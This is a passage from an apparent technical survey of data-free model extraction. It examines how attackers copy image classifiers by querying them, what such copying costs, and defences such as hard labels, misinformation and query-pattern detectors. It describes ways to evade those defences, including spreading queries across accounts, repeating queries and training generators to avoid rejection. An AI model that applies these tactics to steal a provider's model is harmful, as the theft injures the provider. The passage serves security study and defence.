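MetaDFME's lead also depends on the number of steps for the temporary generator. On CIFAR-10, one step gave 81.00%, slightly below DisGUIDE's result, while two gave 85.24% and five gave 83.22%. Nguyen and colleagues chose two after comparing the results on real test images.

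## Whether copying without data is cheaper than training

Copying a classifier without data often takes millions of queries, and *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is hard to avoid. According to the paper, a copier either has real data of the right kind, in which case the target does little more than label it, or needs so many queries that copying no longer saves money compared with training.

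### The argument that copying needs real data

The argument has three premises:

1. Random inputs almost never fall in the region that matters, the one containing inputs like the target's training data.
2. The target's behaviour outside this region need not reveal its behaviour inside it.
3. A copier without prior knowledge can't tell which inputs are inside.

Such a copier therefore has to learn the target's behaviour over the whole input space, which takes a very large number of queries.

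The first premise is hardly in doubt, because random pixels practically never form a photograph. To estimate how rarely they do, Shafran and colleagues sent random images to a CIFAR-10 classifier and counted how many it classified with more than 90% confidence. The share was 0.00001%, or one in ten million, at a softmax temperature of 2, but 59% at the normal temperature of 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the temperature. With ten classes, 90% confidence at a temperature of 2 corresponds to between 98.8% and 99.9% at the normal temperature, so the stricter test counts only extremely confident answers. Confidence is also a poor sign of resemblance, as Black-Box Ripper's pictures of supposed monkeys showed, so the 0.00001% doesn't measure how rarely random pixels form a photograph.

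An example illustrates the second premise. The inputs are points (x, y) with x between 0 and 100, the classifier separates two classes by the line y = αx, and only points with x between 20 and 80 matter. If the same line continues everywhere, the copier has to find only α and can learn it from points anywhere. If the boundary instead follows a different line in each of the two outer regions, each new line adds a slope and an intercept. A copier who doesn't know which region matters then has to find 5 numbers, or 9 if there are two new lines on each side. Shafran and colleagues put the minimum number of queries for the three cases at 2, 6 and 10. The extra bends increase the number of queries needed for copying without changing any answer that an ordinary user cares about.

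The third premise is based on Florian Tramèr's 2021 result that reliably detecting manipulated inputs is about as hard as reliably classifying them. If a copier can judge how likely an image and a label are to belong together in the training data, the copier can classify any image without the target's help by trying every label and picking the most likely one. A copier who can recognise relevant images but not their labels needs the target only to label them, and one who can do neither has to collect data first.

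This requirement is too strict. Tramèr's result is about detectors that also work on slightly altered inputs, and it does not account for how much computation the resulting classifier would need. A copier can benefit from a much cruder filter. With soft labels, the copier could apply the confidence test that Shafran and colleagues used, by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. At the 90% threshold, this test accepts about 84% of real CIFAR-10 test images and almost no random ones, although it would also accept unrealistic images that the target classifies confidently.

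Jagielski and colleagues prove that the conclusion holds for some networks. They construct networks with one hidden layer of 3k units whose output is zero except on a tiny part of the input space. If each input value has p possible levels, this part makes up at most p⁻ᵏ of the space, and finding it can take about pᵏ queries. With 256 brightness levels and nine units (k = 3), it can take about 16.8 million queries. But they designed these networks to be hard to copy. A network trained on photographs also responds to noise, so the theorem doesn't give an estimate of how many queries an ordinary classifier would require.

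### What the target's labels add to real data

Shafran and colleagues tested how much real data matters by training copies on random shares of the target's own training data. On CIFAR-10, they attacked the same 95.54%-accurate target as Truong and colleagues. A copy trained on a tenth of the images, with the target's soft labels, reached 79.21% accuracy, and one trained on half reached 92.09%. On MNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another, the target was 83.64% accurate, and copies trained on the same shares reached 77.85% and 81.94%.

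The copiers then added other queries, such as random images or pictures of house numbers, until the total equalled the size of the training set. This improved results by up to 50% for copiers with 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, but by at most 1.4% for those with half of the images.

Shafran and colleagues also compared copies trained on real images with the target's soft labels, its hard labels or the true labels. With enough real data, the copies were almost equally accurate, and with 30% of the training set they also learned equally fast. Shafran and colleagues therefore call the target a labelling oracle, meaning that it gives the copier only what a human annotator could supply.

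This doesn't carry over to copiers without data. When only 1% of the images were real and the rest of the queries were random, soft labels gave 47.24% accuracy and hard labels 26.43%. With 10% real images, soft labels gave 82.56% and hard labels 81.31%. Human annotators can't replace the target for synthetic queries, because random pixels have no true label, so a copier who starts from noise has to learn everything about the task from the target's answers.

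### A target with misleading answers

To test the second premise, Shafran and colleagues altered the target so that its answers to unfamiliar inputs contained almost no information about the real task. The altered target returns the original classifier's answer if that classifier's confidence on the input, measured at a temperature of 2, is above a threshold. Otherwise it returns a plausible false answer.

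To prepare the false answers, they recorded the classifier's logits for 5,000 training images per class and fitted a statistical model to each class's logits. They also sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures and assigned each group a wrong class. An unfamiliar input gets the wrong class assigned to the group it most resembles, with logits drawn from the model for that wrong class. The false answers look like real ones, and similar inputs tend to get the same false class, so the copier can't expose them by repeating queries.

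Against this target, extra queries were much less useful. Copies trained with them were often no more accurate than copies trained on the real images alone, and some were less accurate. These copies with extra queries also agreed with the false answers more often than chance, so they had used part of their capacity to learn boundaries unrelated to the task. The effect was weaker on MNLI when the extra queries were sentences from Wikipedia or strings of real words, because these share many words with the real data and the classifier answered them confidently.

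The alteration also harms honest users. At a threshold of 90%, 15.9% of real test images got false answers and the target's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. At 95%, accuracy fell to 60.4%. Shafran and colleagues present the altered target as a way to measure how much copiers depend on informative answers, not as a defence.

The experiment shows that synthetic queries fail if the target's answers to them are uninformative, but ordinary targets do give informative answers. For example, Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with unrealistic generated images, and CaBaGE's copy of a CIFAR-100 classifier came within two points of its target. An ordinary network processes synthetic images and photographs with the same filters, and normal training doesn't add the misleading bends of the line example.

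The second premise is therefore true of some networks that could be built, but not of the ones researchers usually attack. Shafran and colleagues accept that DFME, the generator method from Truong and colleagues, works, and they attribute its success to its large query budget. DFME uses 20 million queries, or 400 for every image in the training set. Their case against copying without data therefore depends on the price of those queries.

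### The price of a query

Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 costs $2,400 at Amazon's rate of 4 cents per image, or $2,000 with Google. They treat collecting the images as practically free, since anyone can download pictures of cats and trucks. Copying saves money only if

number of queries × price per query < cost of collecting and labelling the data

DFME uses 20 million queries and breaks even with labelling at $0.00012 per query. Biton Dor and Mirsky's boundary search, BAM, used 0.82 million and would break even at about $0.003. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.0005, DFME would cost $10,000, about four times as much as labelling, and BAM would cost $410, about a sixth as much as labelling. Shafran and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal price makes copying uneconomic therefore holds for DFME, but not for every method that works without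 the training data.

This comparison favours copying too much, because the copies are less accurate than a model trained on all the labelled images. It is fairer to count only the cost of labelling enough images to match the copy's accuracy. DFME's copy reached 88.1%. Shafran and colleagues reached 79.21% with 5,000 real images and 92.09% with 25,000, using the target's labels, and true labels would have served about as well. Labelling 5,000 to 25,000 images costs between $200 and $1,000, so DFME's break-even price falls to between $0.00001 and $0.00005 per query.

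BAM's copy was 74.6% accurate, and a model trained on fewer than 5,000 labelled images would beat that. This puts its break-even price below $0.00024, so at Google's old price the labels are cheaper. But BAM's target was only 82.5% accurate, and the copy reached 90% of that. If BAM did equally well against the 95.5% target, its copy would be about 86% accurate and the break-even price would be between $0.00024 and $0.0012, which would make the comparison close. BAM's results on other targets suggest it might do worse.

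The same arithmetic favours copiers who do have real images. Shafran and colleagues calculate that someone who queries the target with 3,000 real images breaks even at 80 cents per label. That figure compares a partial copy with the cost of labelling the full dataset, and a copier has no reason to pay 80 cents for a label when an annotator charges 4 cents. But even if the target's labels are no better than an annotator's, they are 80 times cheaper at $0.0005 each, so labelling all 50,000 training images would cost $25 instead of $2,000.

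These sums leave out computing, expertise and the queries used to find good settings. BAM queried the CIFAR-10 target in three minutes, but training the copy took four hours on a graphics card. Training took two days for the larger monkey pictures.

### Cases where the sum changes

Free images and 4-cent labels are typical of research benchmarks, but not of the most valuable models. Shafran and colleagues name medical data as an exception, because both the images and the labels are likely to be expensive. For illustration, if a specialist charged $5 per label, labelling 60,000 scans would cost $300,000, and 20 million queries would cost the same at 1.5 cents each. Even with 4-cent labels, DFME at $0.0005 per query is cheaper once collecting an image costs more than about 13 cents.

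It is unclear whether copying without data works on tasks such as classifying medical scans, because 45 of the 47 papers on stealing image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed covered attacks on classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. A medical service may also charge far more per query than a general one, and a copier without real scans has no good way to check whether the copy is safe to use.

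The owner's costs also grow with the size of the training set, but the number of queries needed to copy the classifier doesn't have to grow at the same rate. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, considered a target trained on a billion labelled images and a copier with part of a public collection of 1.3 million.

If the model runs on the copier's own device, queries are free. Twenty million of them take less than six hours at a thousand per second, or 23 days at ten per second. A provider also can't easily cut off suspicious users. Biton Dor and Mirsky give the example of a self-driving car, whose computer can't stop classifying what the camera sees, because a false alarm could cause an accident. But someone who owns the device may be able to read the model's file directly, which would make querying unnecessary.

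The cost of labels is the wrong measure for copiers who want to mount transfer attacks, because they aren't trying to save on training. Their copy also doesn't need to be accurate. In Pei and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, images altered using copies barely better than guessing still fooled the target about half the time when large changes were allowed. On CIFAR-100, copies from all six methods were between 16% and 22% accurate, but nearly all their attack success rates were around 90%. The natural alternative to making a copy is to alter each image using zeroth-order gradient estimates from the target. A copy takes many queries to make but can then be used to alter any number of images without further queries, so it is useful mainly to someone who plans many attacks.

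### Public photographs as queries

*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the best reply to Shafran and colleagues, accepts that generator methods are wasteful and proposes E3, a simpler method that uses no synthetic queries. The copier uses photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with a thousand classes. A language model compares the names of these classes with those of the target's classes, and the copier picks more images from classes with similar names. The copier queries the target once per image and trains the copy on the soft labels, first with small, randomly cropped versions of the images to save computing time and then with full-size images.

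E3 used 100,000 queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the copy reached 94.37% accuracy, compared with the target's 94.97%. In the same test, DFME used 20 million queries and its copy reached only 40.61%. E3 also took about a fifth of DFME's computing time. For a second target, E3's copy was almost 63 points more accurate than DFME's.

These margins exaggerate E3's advantage, because DFME did far worse here than in Truong and colleagues' own experiments, where it reached 88.1%. E3 beats that figure by about six points, and DisGUIDE reached 94.02% on a similar target using only generated images. But DisGUIDE also needed 20 million queries, so the two-hundredfold reduction in queries is more reliable than the lead in accuracy.

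Zhu and colleagues call the method data-free because the photographs don't come from the target's task. This is a loose use of the term, since the copier still has real images, and ImageNet has many pictures of dogs, cats and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. The class names hardly matter, because choosing ImageNet photographs at random lowered accuracy by only 0.37 points. A copier who knew only that the target classifies everyday photographs would therefore have done almost as well.

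E3 also softens the target's answers with a temperature of 1,000. Zhu and colleagues present this as the first use of temperature in extraction with only query access, but Jagielski and colleagues had already done it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, accuracy clearly rose with temperature up to about 10, then levelled off. With 50,000 images of the original kind as queries, the copy slightly outperformed its target, by 95.48% to 94.97%. This raises some doubt about the finding that soft labels are no better than true ones, since a different training procedure might get more out of them. But the copy reached only 94.11% without the small cropped images, so soft labels alone don't explain its lead.

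At $0.0005 per query, E3's 100,000 queries cost $50, and the method breaks even with full labelling at 2.4 cents per query. For everyday photographs, a copier can therefore save on both data and queries. Shafran and colleagues thought this impossible unless the answers to unfamiliar inputs are informative, and E3 meets that condition because its inputs aren't very unfamiliar. The result supports their view that prior knowledge matters more than clever queries, but it also shows that a copier can get that knowledge cheaply for ordinary tasks.

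### Why scores from different papers don't compare

DFME's results on CIFAR-10 vary enormously between papers:

| Tested by | Target | Labels | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Share of target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | ResNet-34-8x | Soft | 20 million | 88.1% | 0.92 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Soft | 20 million | 40.61% | 0.43 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-34 | Soft | 20 million | 31.18% | 0.32 |
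| Biton Dor and Mirsky | AlexNet | Soft | 10 million | 58% | 0.70 |
| Biton Dor and Mirsky | DenseNet | Soft | 10 million | 56% | 0.73 |
| Biton Dor and Mirsky | LeNet | Soft | 10 million | 35% | 0.42 |
| Pei and colleagues | ResNet-34 | Hard | 250,000 | 12.35% | – |

In the last row, the budget of 250,000 queries allows only about 140 rounds of DFME instead of 11,000, and hard labels make its gradient estimates useless. The 12.35% result shows that DFME is unsuitable for a copier with hard labels and a small budget, but it does not measure how well the method works under the conditions it was designed for.

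Biton Dor and Mirsky's 58% is far below what Truong and colleagues reached with as many queries, so the query budget doesn't explain the difference. The different target could explain it, and so could the default settings, which Truong and colleagues had chosen for their own target. The architecture seems to matter a good deal, because LeNet was a more accurate target than DenseNet but gave a much worse copy.

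Zhu and colleagues' figures are the most puzzling. Zhu and colleagues used the same number of queries, soft labels and an equally accurate target of a closely related design, yet their copy was 57 points less accurate than the original one. The remaining differences are in the settings and the code. The range of input values is one possible cause, as in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of DisGUIDE, but nobody has tested whether it explains this gap.

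Each paper in the table except the first used DFME as a baseline for a new method, and each got a worse result than DFME's developers did. MAZE also did worse than its developers had reported when Truong and colleagues reproduced it. Researchers generally have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune its rivals. A ranking within one paper at least holds the target constant, but the size of the lead may mostly reflect who did the tuning.

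Success rates for transfer attacks are even harder to compare. Images made with Biton Dor and Mirsky's DFME copy, which had 58% accuracy, fooled the CIFAR-10 target 35% of the time. Images made with Pei and colleagues' much worse copy succeeded 50% of the time, using the same type of attack and nearly the same limit on how much an image could be changed. Oliynyk and colleagues found twelve papers that reported such rates, with limits ranging from 1% to 90% of the full brightness range. Larger changes fool a classifier more easily, whatever the quality of the copy.

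### Standards for evaluating extraction

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing two attacks only if the copiers have the same knowledge. They classify that knowledge by the data the copier has (the original kind, related data, unrelated data or none), the answers it receives (labels, probabilities or explanations), and whether it knows the target's architecture. This gives 24 combinations. Of the 47 papers in their review, no combination has more than 11, and a quarter of the combinations have none.

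Even these groups are rather coarse. Oliynyk and colleagues count an attack as data-free if the copy trains on no real images, even if the copier used real images to train the generator. DFME and a method based on Stable Diffusion could therefore be in the same group, although a copier using Stable Diffusion starts with far more prior knowledge. Oliynyk and colleagues do ask researchers to report every pretrained model they use, which would show this difference.

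For the experiments themselves, they give the following advice:

- Report the target's accuracy along with the copy's, and report fidelity too. A copy with 75% accuracy is a success against a target with 80% and a failure against one with 95%.
- Attack the same target as earlier papers, or one trained to about the same accuracy, and leave the standard test set unchanged.
- Separate the query budget from the number of queries the attack needed, since accuracy may level off long before the budget runs out. If the copier uses the target to label a validation set, those queries count as well.
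- Test each part of a new method separately, and publish negative results.

They also suggest dividing the number of queries by the size of the target's training set, so that attacks on small and large tasks can be compared. Attacks with real images mostly use between 0.01 and 1 query per training image, while data-free attacks with millions of queries use at least 100. BAM's 16.4 for CIFAR-10 is unusually low for an attack without data.

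The ratio of queries to training images is only useful if researchers count the training set the same way. Biton Dor and Mirsky report 4.28 queries per training image for the monkey classifier and describe this as close to the ideal of one. The attack used 1.41 million queries, so that ratio implies a training set of about 330,000 images, but the public collection has only about 1,400. They may have counted altered versions of each picture. The attack used roughly a thousand queries for each original photograph.

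Oliynyk and colleagues recommend tests on commercial services, which would be more realistic. But the provider may change the model at any time, the copier often can't measure accuracy on the original task, and query limits can rule out methods that need many queries. Such tests do provide an actual price, which can't be determined from query counts alone.

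## What a provider can withhold, alter or detect

Besides setting the price of a query, a provider decides how much each answer contains, whether it is true, and which users may keep asking. Defences against copying rely on one or more of these choices. People who copy a classifier without data are in one respect the easiest to defend against, because honest users rarely send queries like theirs.

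### Withholding probabilities

The simplest defence is to return only hard labels, which takes no extra computing and leaves the target's accuracy unchanged. This stops attacks such as BAM, which need the probabilities to choose their queries, and lowers the accuracy of DFME's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from about 88% to 68%.

Other methods lose much less accuracy. DisGUIDE's CIFAR-10 copy falls from 94% to 88% with hard labels. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) copied a CIFAR-100 classifier with 74.53% accuracy. DFMS reached 68.71% with hard labels, while DFME reached 52.27% with soft ones, so the choice of method can matter more than the type of label.

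Hard labels make copying more expensive. DisGUIDE's 8 million hard-label queries would cost $4,000 at Google's 2016 rate, about ten times as much as BAM's soft-label queries. The two attacks had different targets, so the comparison is rough.

A copier who starts with a few real images loses even less when the provider hides the probabilities. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues tested this in *PRADA* (2018) with handwritten digits and traffic signs. Hiding the probabilities barely changed the copy's fidelity, but it made transfer attacks less successful.

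Rounding the probabilities is a compromise that hides least from copiers who query near the boundary. In the three-class example on the plane, the soft label at (3, 2) is 67%, 24% and 9% after rounding to whole percentages. A copier would calculate from this that A's logit is 1.03 above B's, when the true difference is 1. At (8, 2), deep inside A's region, the rounded answer is 100%, 0% and 0%, which is no more informative than a hard label.

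Rounding the target's answers should also disrupt DFME, which compares the answers to images that differ by about 0.001. The rounded answers to two such images would usually be identical. The copier could compare images that differ more, or switch to a method such as DisGUIDE, which calculates its gradients from the copies.

With this defence, honest users no longer see the target classifier's estimate of its uncertainty. A clinic that sends doubtful scans to a specialist, for example, needs to know whether the classifier's confidence was 51% or 99%.

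### Altering every answer

A provider can keep returning probabilities but make them misleading. One early defence changes the probabilities but not the most likely class, so accuracy is unchanged. The copier can respond by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the top class, which is called hard-label copying. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, found that this defence was only marginally better than none, and *Isolation and Induction* (2023) also notes that it fails against hard-label copying.

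Stronger alterations also change the top class. Prediction poisoning returns

y′ = (1 − α)y + αη

where y is the target's true soft label and η is a list of probabilities chosen to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. Raising α gives more protection but alters every user's answers. When Kariyappa and Qureshi raised it far enough, the target's accuracy fell to 0%, while copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still close to 50% accurate. The altered answers remained correlated with the true ones, so copies could still learn from them.

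A provider that returns only hard labels can randomly give the wrong class for some queries. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested this on classifiers of graphs by changing 10% of the answers. The paper's proposed attack still worked better than the other attacks tested. Honest users also get the wrong answers, and if the errors are independent, a copier can correct for them by repeating each query and taking the most common answer.

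### False answers to unfamiliar inputs

Kariyappa and Qureshi's adaptive misinformation alters answers only for inputs that look unfamiliar. It uses a second network, the misinformation model, trained on the provider's real data to give wrong answers. If q_y is the probability that this network assigns to the correct class, training minimises

−log(1 − q_y)

which is lowest when q_y is zero. For each query, the provider looks at the target's highest class probability, y_max, and mixes the two networks' outputs. The misinformation model's share is

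α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

where τ is a threshold and ν is 1,000. With τ = 0.9, a query on which the target is 91% confident gets practically the true answer, and one at 89% gets practically the false one.

This only works if the target's predictions have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary classifiers often give high-confidence predictions even on random images, as Shafran and colleagues found. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore also train the target to give every class the same probability on a set of unrelated images.

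Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence against attacks that start from real images, including Knockoff Nets. For a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the copy's accuracy was 14.3% under this defence, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. The target's accuracy was about 91% under both defences, down from 98.2% without one. They report that the defence reduces accuracy for honest users by less than half a percentage point, but that figure doesn't apply to this flower result.

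Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, tested adaptive misinformation against attacks without data and compared it with a defence of their own. MisGUIDE judges familiarity with a separate network, a vision transformer pretrained on a large photograph collection. The provider uses it to turn each training image into a list of 1,024 numbers, and calculates the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c of these lists for every class c. A query with the list h then has the distance

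min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

from the training data. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, counts a deviation as large if the class rarely varies in that direction. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the provider returns a random answer with probability p and the true one otherwise. Gurve and colleagues recommend p = 0.7.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The last row is the accuracy that honest users get.

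| Attack | No defence | Adaptive misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, soft labels | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| DisGUIDE, soft labels | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| DisGUIDE, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Target on real test images | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Both defences made the copies nearly useless, even with hard labels, and MisGUIDE lowered accuracy for honest users far less than adaptive misinformation did. But the comparison uses only one setting for each defence. Adaptive misinformation protected the target better in all three tests, and a lower threshold would have given up some of that protection for higher accuracy.

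MisGUIDE's detector is a vision transformer that, once adapted to CIFAR-10, classifies the images with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the target it protects. A provider that could run such a network on every query would probably offer it to customers instead of the target. It is less clear how well MisGUIDE works when the detector is weaker than the target.

A copier could weaken MisGUIDE by repeating queries, if the provider draws a new random number each time. With ten classes and p = 0.7, the target returns its real prediction 37% of the time and each other class 7% of the time. Out of 30 answers to the same query, about 11 would be the real prediction and about two would be any given alternative, but the copier would need 30 times as many queries. Repeating queries doesn't work against adaptive misinformation, which gives the same answer to the same input.

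### Why false answers fit this threat, and whom they harm

Returning false answers to unfamiliar queries is a defence well suited to attacks without data. Almost all of the copier's queries are unfamiliar, so the provider can spoil most of the transfer set while changing few answers to honest users. The copier also can't easily detect the false answers, because its synthetic inputs have no correct labels to compare them with, whereas someone with a few labelled photographs could check the target's answers on those.

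Kariyappa and Qureshi consider whether a copier could identify the true answers by their high confidence. To prevent this, they suggest adjusting the two networks so that their confidence levels look alike. Even if the copier could identify the true answers, only the few queries that passed as familiar would be useful, so the attack would still need many more queries. They concede that a copier with unlimited queries could copy the whole system, including the defence. Shafran and colleagues' altered target, which returned plausible false answers, similarly made extra queries nearly useless.

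The harm falls on honest users with unusual inputs. Doctors have most reason to want a second opinion on cases such as a rare skin disease, but a photograph of one may differ from the training data of a classifier trained mostly on common diseases. Under adaptive misinformation, the doctor would then receive an answer from a network trained to be wrong, with no sign of a problem.

Average accuracy doesn't show how concentrated this harm is. Adaptive misinformation lowered the CIFAR-10 target's accuracy by 18.3 points, so it must have given false answers for at least 18% of the real test images. MisGUIDE's loss of 3.7 points suggests that its detector flagged roughly 6% of them, if the target is normally about as accurate on the flagged images as on the rest. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so customers with different cameras or backgrounds would probably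 get more false answers.

Refusing to answer would be safer for honest users, since they would know to look elsewhere. But a copier can learn from each refusal that an input doesn't resemble the training data, and could train a generator to avoid rejection.

### Training a target that is harder to copy

Some defences change the target model. One gives inconsistent answers to a copier's queries by training several models together to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. In Mei and colleagues' comparison, this defence lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy made with Knockoff Nets from 87.11% to 68.50%. *Isolation and Induction* also builds resistance into the target's parameters, because many other defences need much extra computation and lose too much accuracy for the protection they give.

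MeCo was designed specifically against attacks without data. The provider retrains the target and randomly alters its inputs to disturb the copy's training. Mei and colleagues measured the accuracy of copies with and without it:

| Target | DFME, soft labels: undefended | With MeCo | DFMS, hard labels: undefended | With MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.85% | 79.98% | 97.95% | 98.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.51% | 70.20% | 73.78% | 74.51% |
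| CIFAR-10 | 91.12% | 77.25% | 89.01% | 80.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.27% | 22.12% | 68.71% | 65.85% |

MeCo hurt DFME on every task but had much less effect on DFMS, whose copies of the two simplest targets improved slightly. This is probably because DFME estimates gradients from tiny differences between the target's answers, which random changes to the inputs can easily obscure, while DFMS needs only the label. The comparison doesn't give the accuracy of the MeCo-trained targets, so it doesn't show how much accuracy honest users would lose.

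### Looking for patterns in a user's queries

A provider can also try to recognise copiers and block them or give them false answers. For each new query from a user, the detection method PRADA finds that user's closest earlier query that the target put in the same class and records the distance between the two. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to follow a bell curve for honest users. Attacks that repeatedly alter stored images by a fixed amount produce many nearly equal distances instead.

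Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which scores how closely they follow a bell curve on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if the score falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.96 on handwritten digits, PRADA detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, shortly after the attacker moved from real images to altered ones. It needed 5,560 queries to detect one of Tramèr and colleagues' attacks, which begins with random inputs. It raised no false alarms for the simulated honest users.

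Attacks were harder to detect for traffic signs. A threshold that caused no false alarms missed one attack, and a higher one that caught every attack wrongly flagged a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached. Photographs of the same sign are close together and those of different signs are far apart, so the distances don't follow a bell curve.

A more basic problem is that PRADA would probably miss a copier who sends unshaped noise, as Roberts and colleagues did. Distances between independent random images follow a bell curve quite closely. Juuti and colleagues even classed users who sent uniformly random images as honest, and counted it as a success when PRADA raised no alarm.

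Real photographs can also get past PRADA. Mei and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images to query a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of honest queries, PRADA accepted 95.5% of the copier's queries.

### Counting low-confidence queries

A test that takes less computation is to check how often the target's confidence is low. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of honest CIFAR-10 queries also accepted 34.5% of the copier's CIFAR-100 images. The threshold is a poor test of a single query, but over many queries, the share below it separates copiers from honest users much better. Out of 100 queries, an honest user would send about 5 below the threshold and the copier about 65. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest blocking users whose share of unfamiliar queries is too high.

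How well the test works depends on the task and the users. A Fashion-MNIST classifier assigned such high confidence to handwritten digits that the same kind of threshold accepted 90.6% of them. When the honest users of the CIFAR-10 classifier sent photographs from a different dataset, STL-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of their photographs also accepted 57.8% of the copier's images.

Attacks with a generator may also produce few low-confidence queries, as Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest. BAM's queries should be much easier to spot.

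Mei and colleagues' own defence, D-ADD, replaces confidence with a comparison of features, the numbers that the target computes just before its last layer. For each user, the provider stores the features of the latest 16 or 32 queries and groups them by predicted class. It then compares each group's mean μₐ and covariance Σₐ with those of the training images, μᵣ and Σᵣ:

d = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^(1/2))

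Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the average distance over the classes is too large, the user gets random labels.

Against DFME and DFMS, this reduced copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier to 10.49% and 10.24% accuracy, about chance, while the target's accuracy stayed at 94.27%. D-ADD also worked better with unfamiliar honest users. With STL-10 photographs as the honest queries, it accepted only 5.7% of the copier's images while accepting 95% of the honest ones. These are the best results of any defence here, but its developers produced them, using attacks that weren't designed to avoid it.

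Like PRADA, D-ADD can only compare queries that the provider can trace to the same customer. Copiers can weaken any such test by spreading their queries across several accounts. Stricter checks on new accounts could make this harder, but they also burden honest customers.

### Looking for a search in progress

Queries generated with Stable Diffusion look like ordinary photographs, so tests for unfamiliar inputs may miss them. Thesia and Suthar, who proposed the DiMEx attack, also propose a defence against it that combines two checks and uses the order of the queries.

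For the first check, the provider trains several small models on different parts of the training data. If too few of them agree with the target about a query, the provider flags it. The second check follows the target's features h from one query to the next. The change at step t is vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, and the provider averages the cosine of the angle between successive changes:

cos = vₜ·vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖)

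Someone who is searching for a particular kind of image should keep moving in a similar direction, which makes the average positive.

On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 84.9% without a defence, 55.4% with the first check, 41.2% with the second and 21.6% with both. PRADA reduced the rate to 61.2%. The combined defence lowered accuracy for honest users by 1.4 points and raised the response time from 12.4 to 14.2 milliseconds. But Thesia and Suthar don't define a successful attack or give a false-alarm rate, and they tested the defence only against their own attack.

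When an honest user's queries are independent, the expected average cosine is about −0.5, not about 0 as they assume, because hₜ enters vₜ with a plus sign and vₜ₊₁ with a minus sign, so successive changes tend to point in opposite directions. This makes independent honest queries easier to tell from a search than they assumed. The second check would also probably miss DFME and DisGUIDE, because their generators make each image in a batch from new random numbers. A car approaching a traffic sign could look like a search, because its photographs change steadily in one direction.

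### Judging each query by its content

*FlowGuard* doesn't need to know who sent a query. The provider trains a model of how likely each possible input is among legitimate data, and blocks queries whose likelihood is too low. The model is a continuous normalizing flow, which learns to transform random noise into realistic inputs gradually, from time 0 to time 1. Running it backwards turns a query x into a noise point z₀, and its log-likelihood is

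log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z) dt

The first term measures how typical z₀ is of the noise. In the second term, f gives the speed and direction of the transformation at each moment, and the integral corrects for how much the transformation stretches or compresses the space along the way.

FlowGuard is intended to protect intrusion detectors in energy systems, but its experiments used CIFAR-10, with 200 attack queries and 200 real images in each. The experiments compared it with PRADA and with FDINet, which looks for distortions in the target's internal features.

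| Detector | MAZE queries detected | DisGUIDE queries detected | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 100% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 100% | 17% |

When the attack queries came from many accounts instead of one, PRADA detected none of them, while FlowGuard's results stayed the same.

A false-alarm rate of 17% is too high for most services, since it blocks about one honest query in six. It looks more acceptable in the experiment because half the queries there are attacks. If one query in a thousand came from a copier, FlowGuard would block about 170 honest queries for each attack query it stopped. A lower threshold would block fewer honest queries and could still catch DisGUIDE's queries, which all scored below every real image, but it would let through more of MAZE's.

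The FlowGuard paper reports one run of each experiment, all on a single target. It notes that a copier who knew about the defence could train the generator to produce more likely images. It also cites evidence that such likelihood models can rate photographs of house numbers as more likely than the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on, so the test may fail against copiers who use simple real images.

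### Prices, limits and models on a device

Higher prices and query limits hinder every method, because they don't depend on what the queries look like. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, DisGUIDE's 8 million queries would take almost 22 years and BAM's 0.82 million more than two. At ten queries per second, the 8 million would take about nine days. The daily limit would leave a hobbyist with enough queries, but not a factory that inspects every product on a conveyor belt. An attacker can also get around per-account limits, like per-account detection, by spreading queries over several accounts.

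*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* notes that hosted models have the general advantage of letting the provider monitor queries and restrict access. If the model runs on a user's device, the provider normally can't count the queries, charge for them or stop them. Hard labels and a retrained target still offer some protection. False answers do too, if the provider can keep the user from reading or removing the code that produces them. But a copier with unlimited free queries can repeat them and discard most of the answers.

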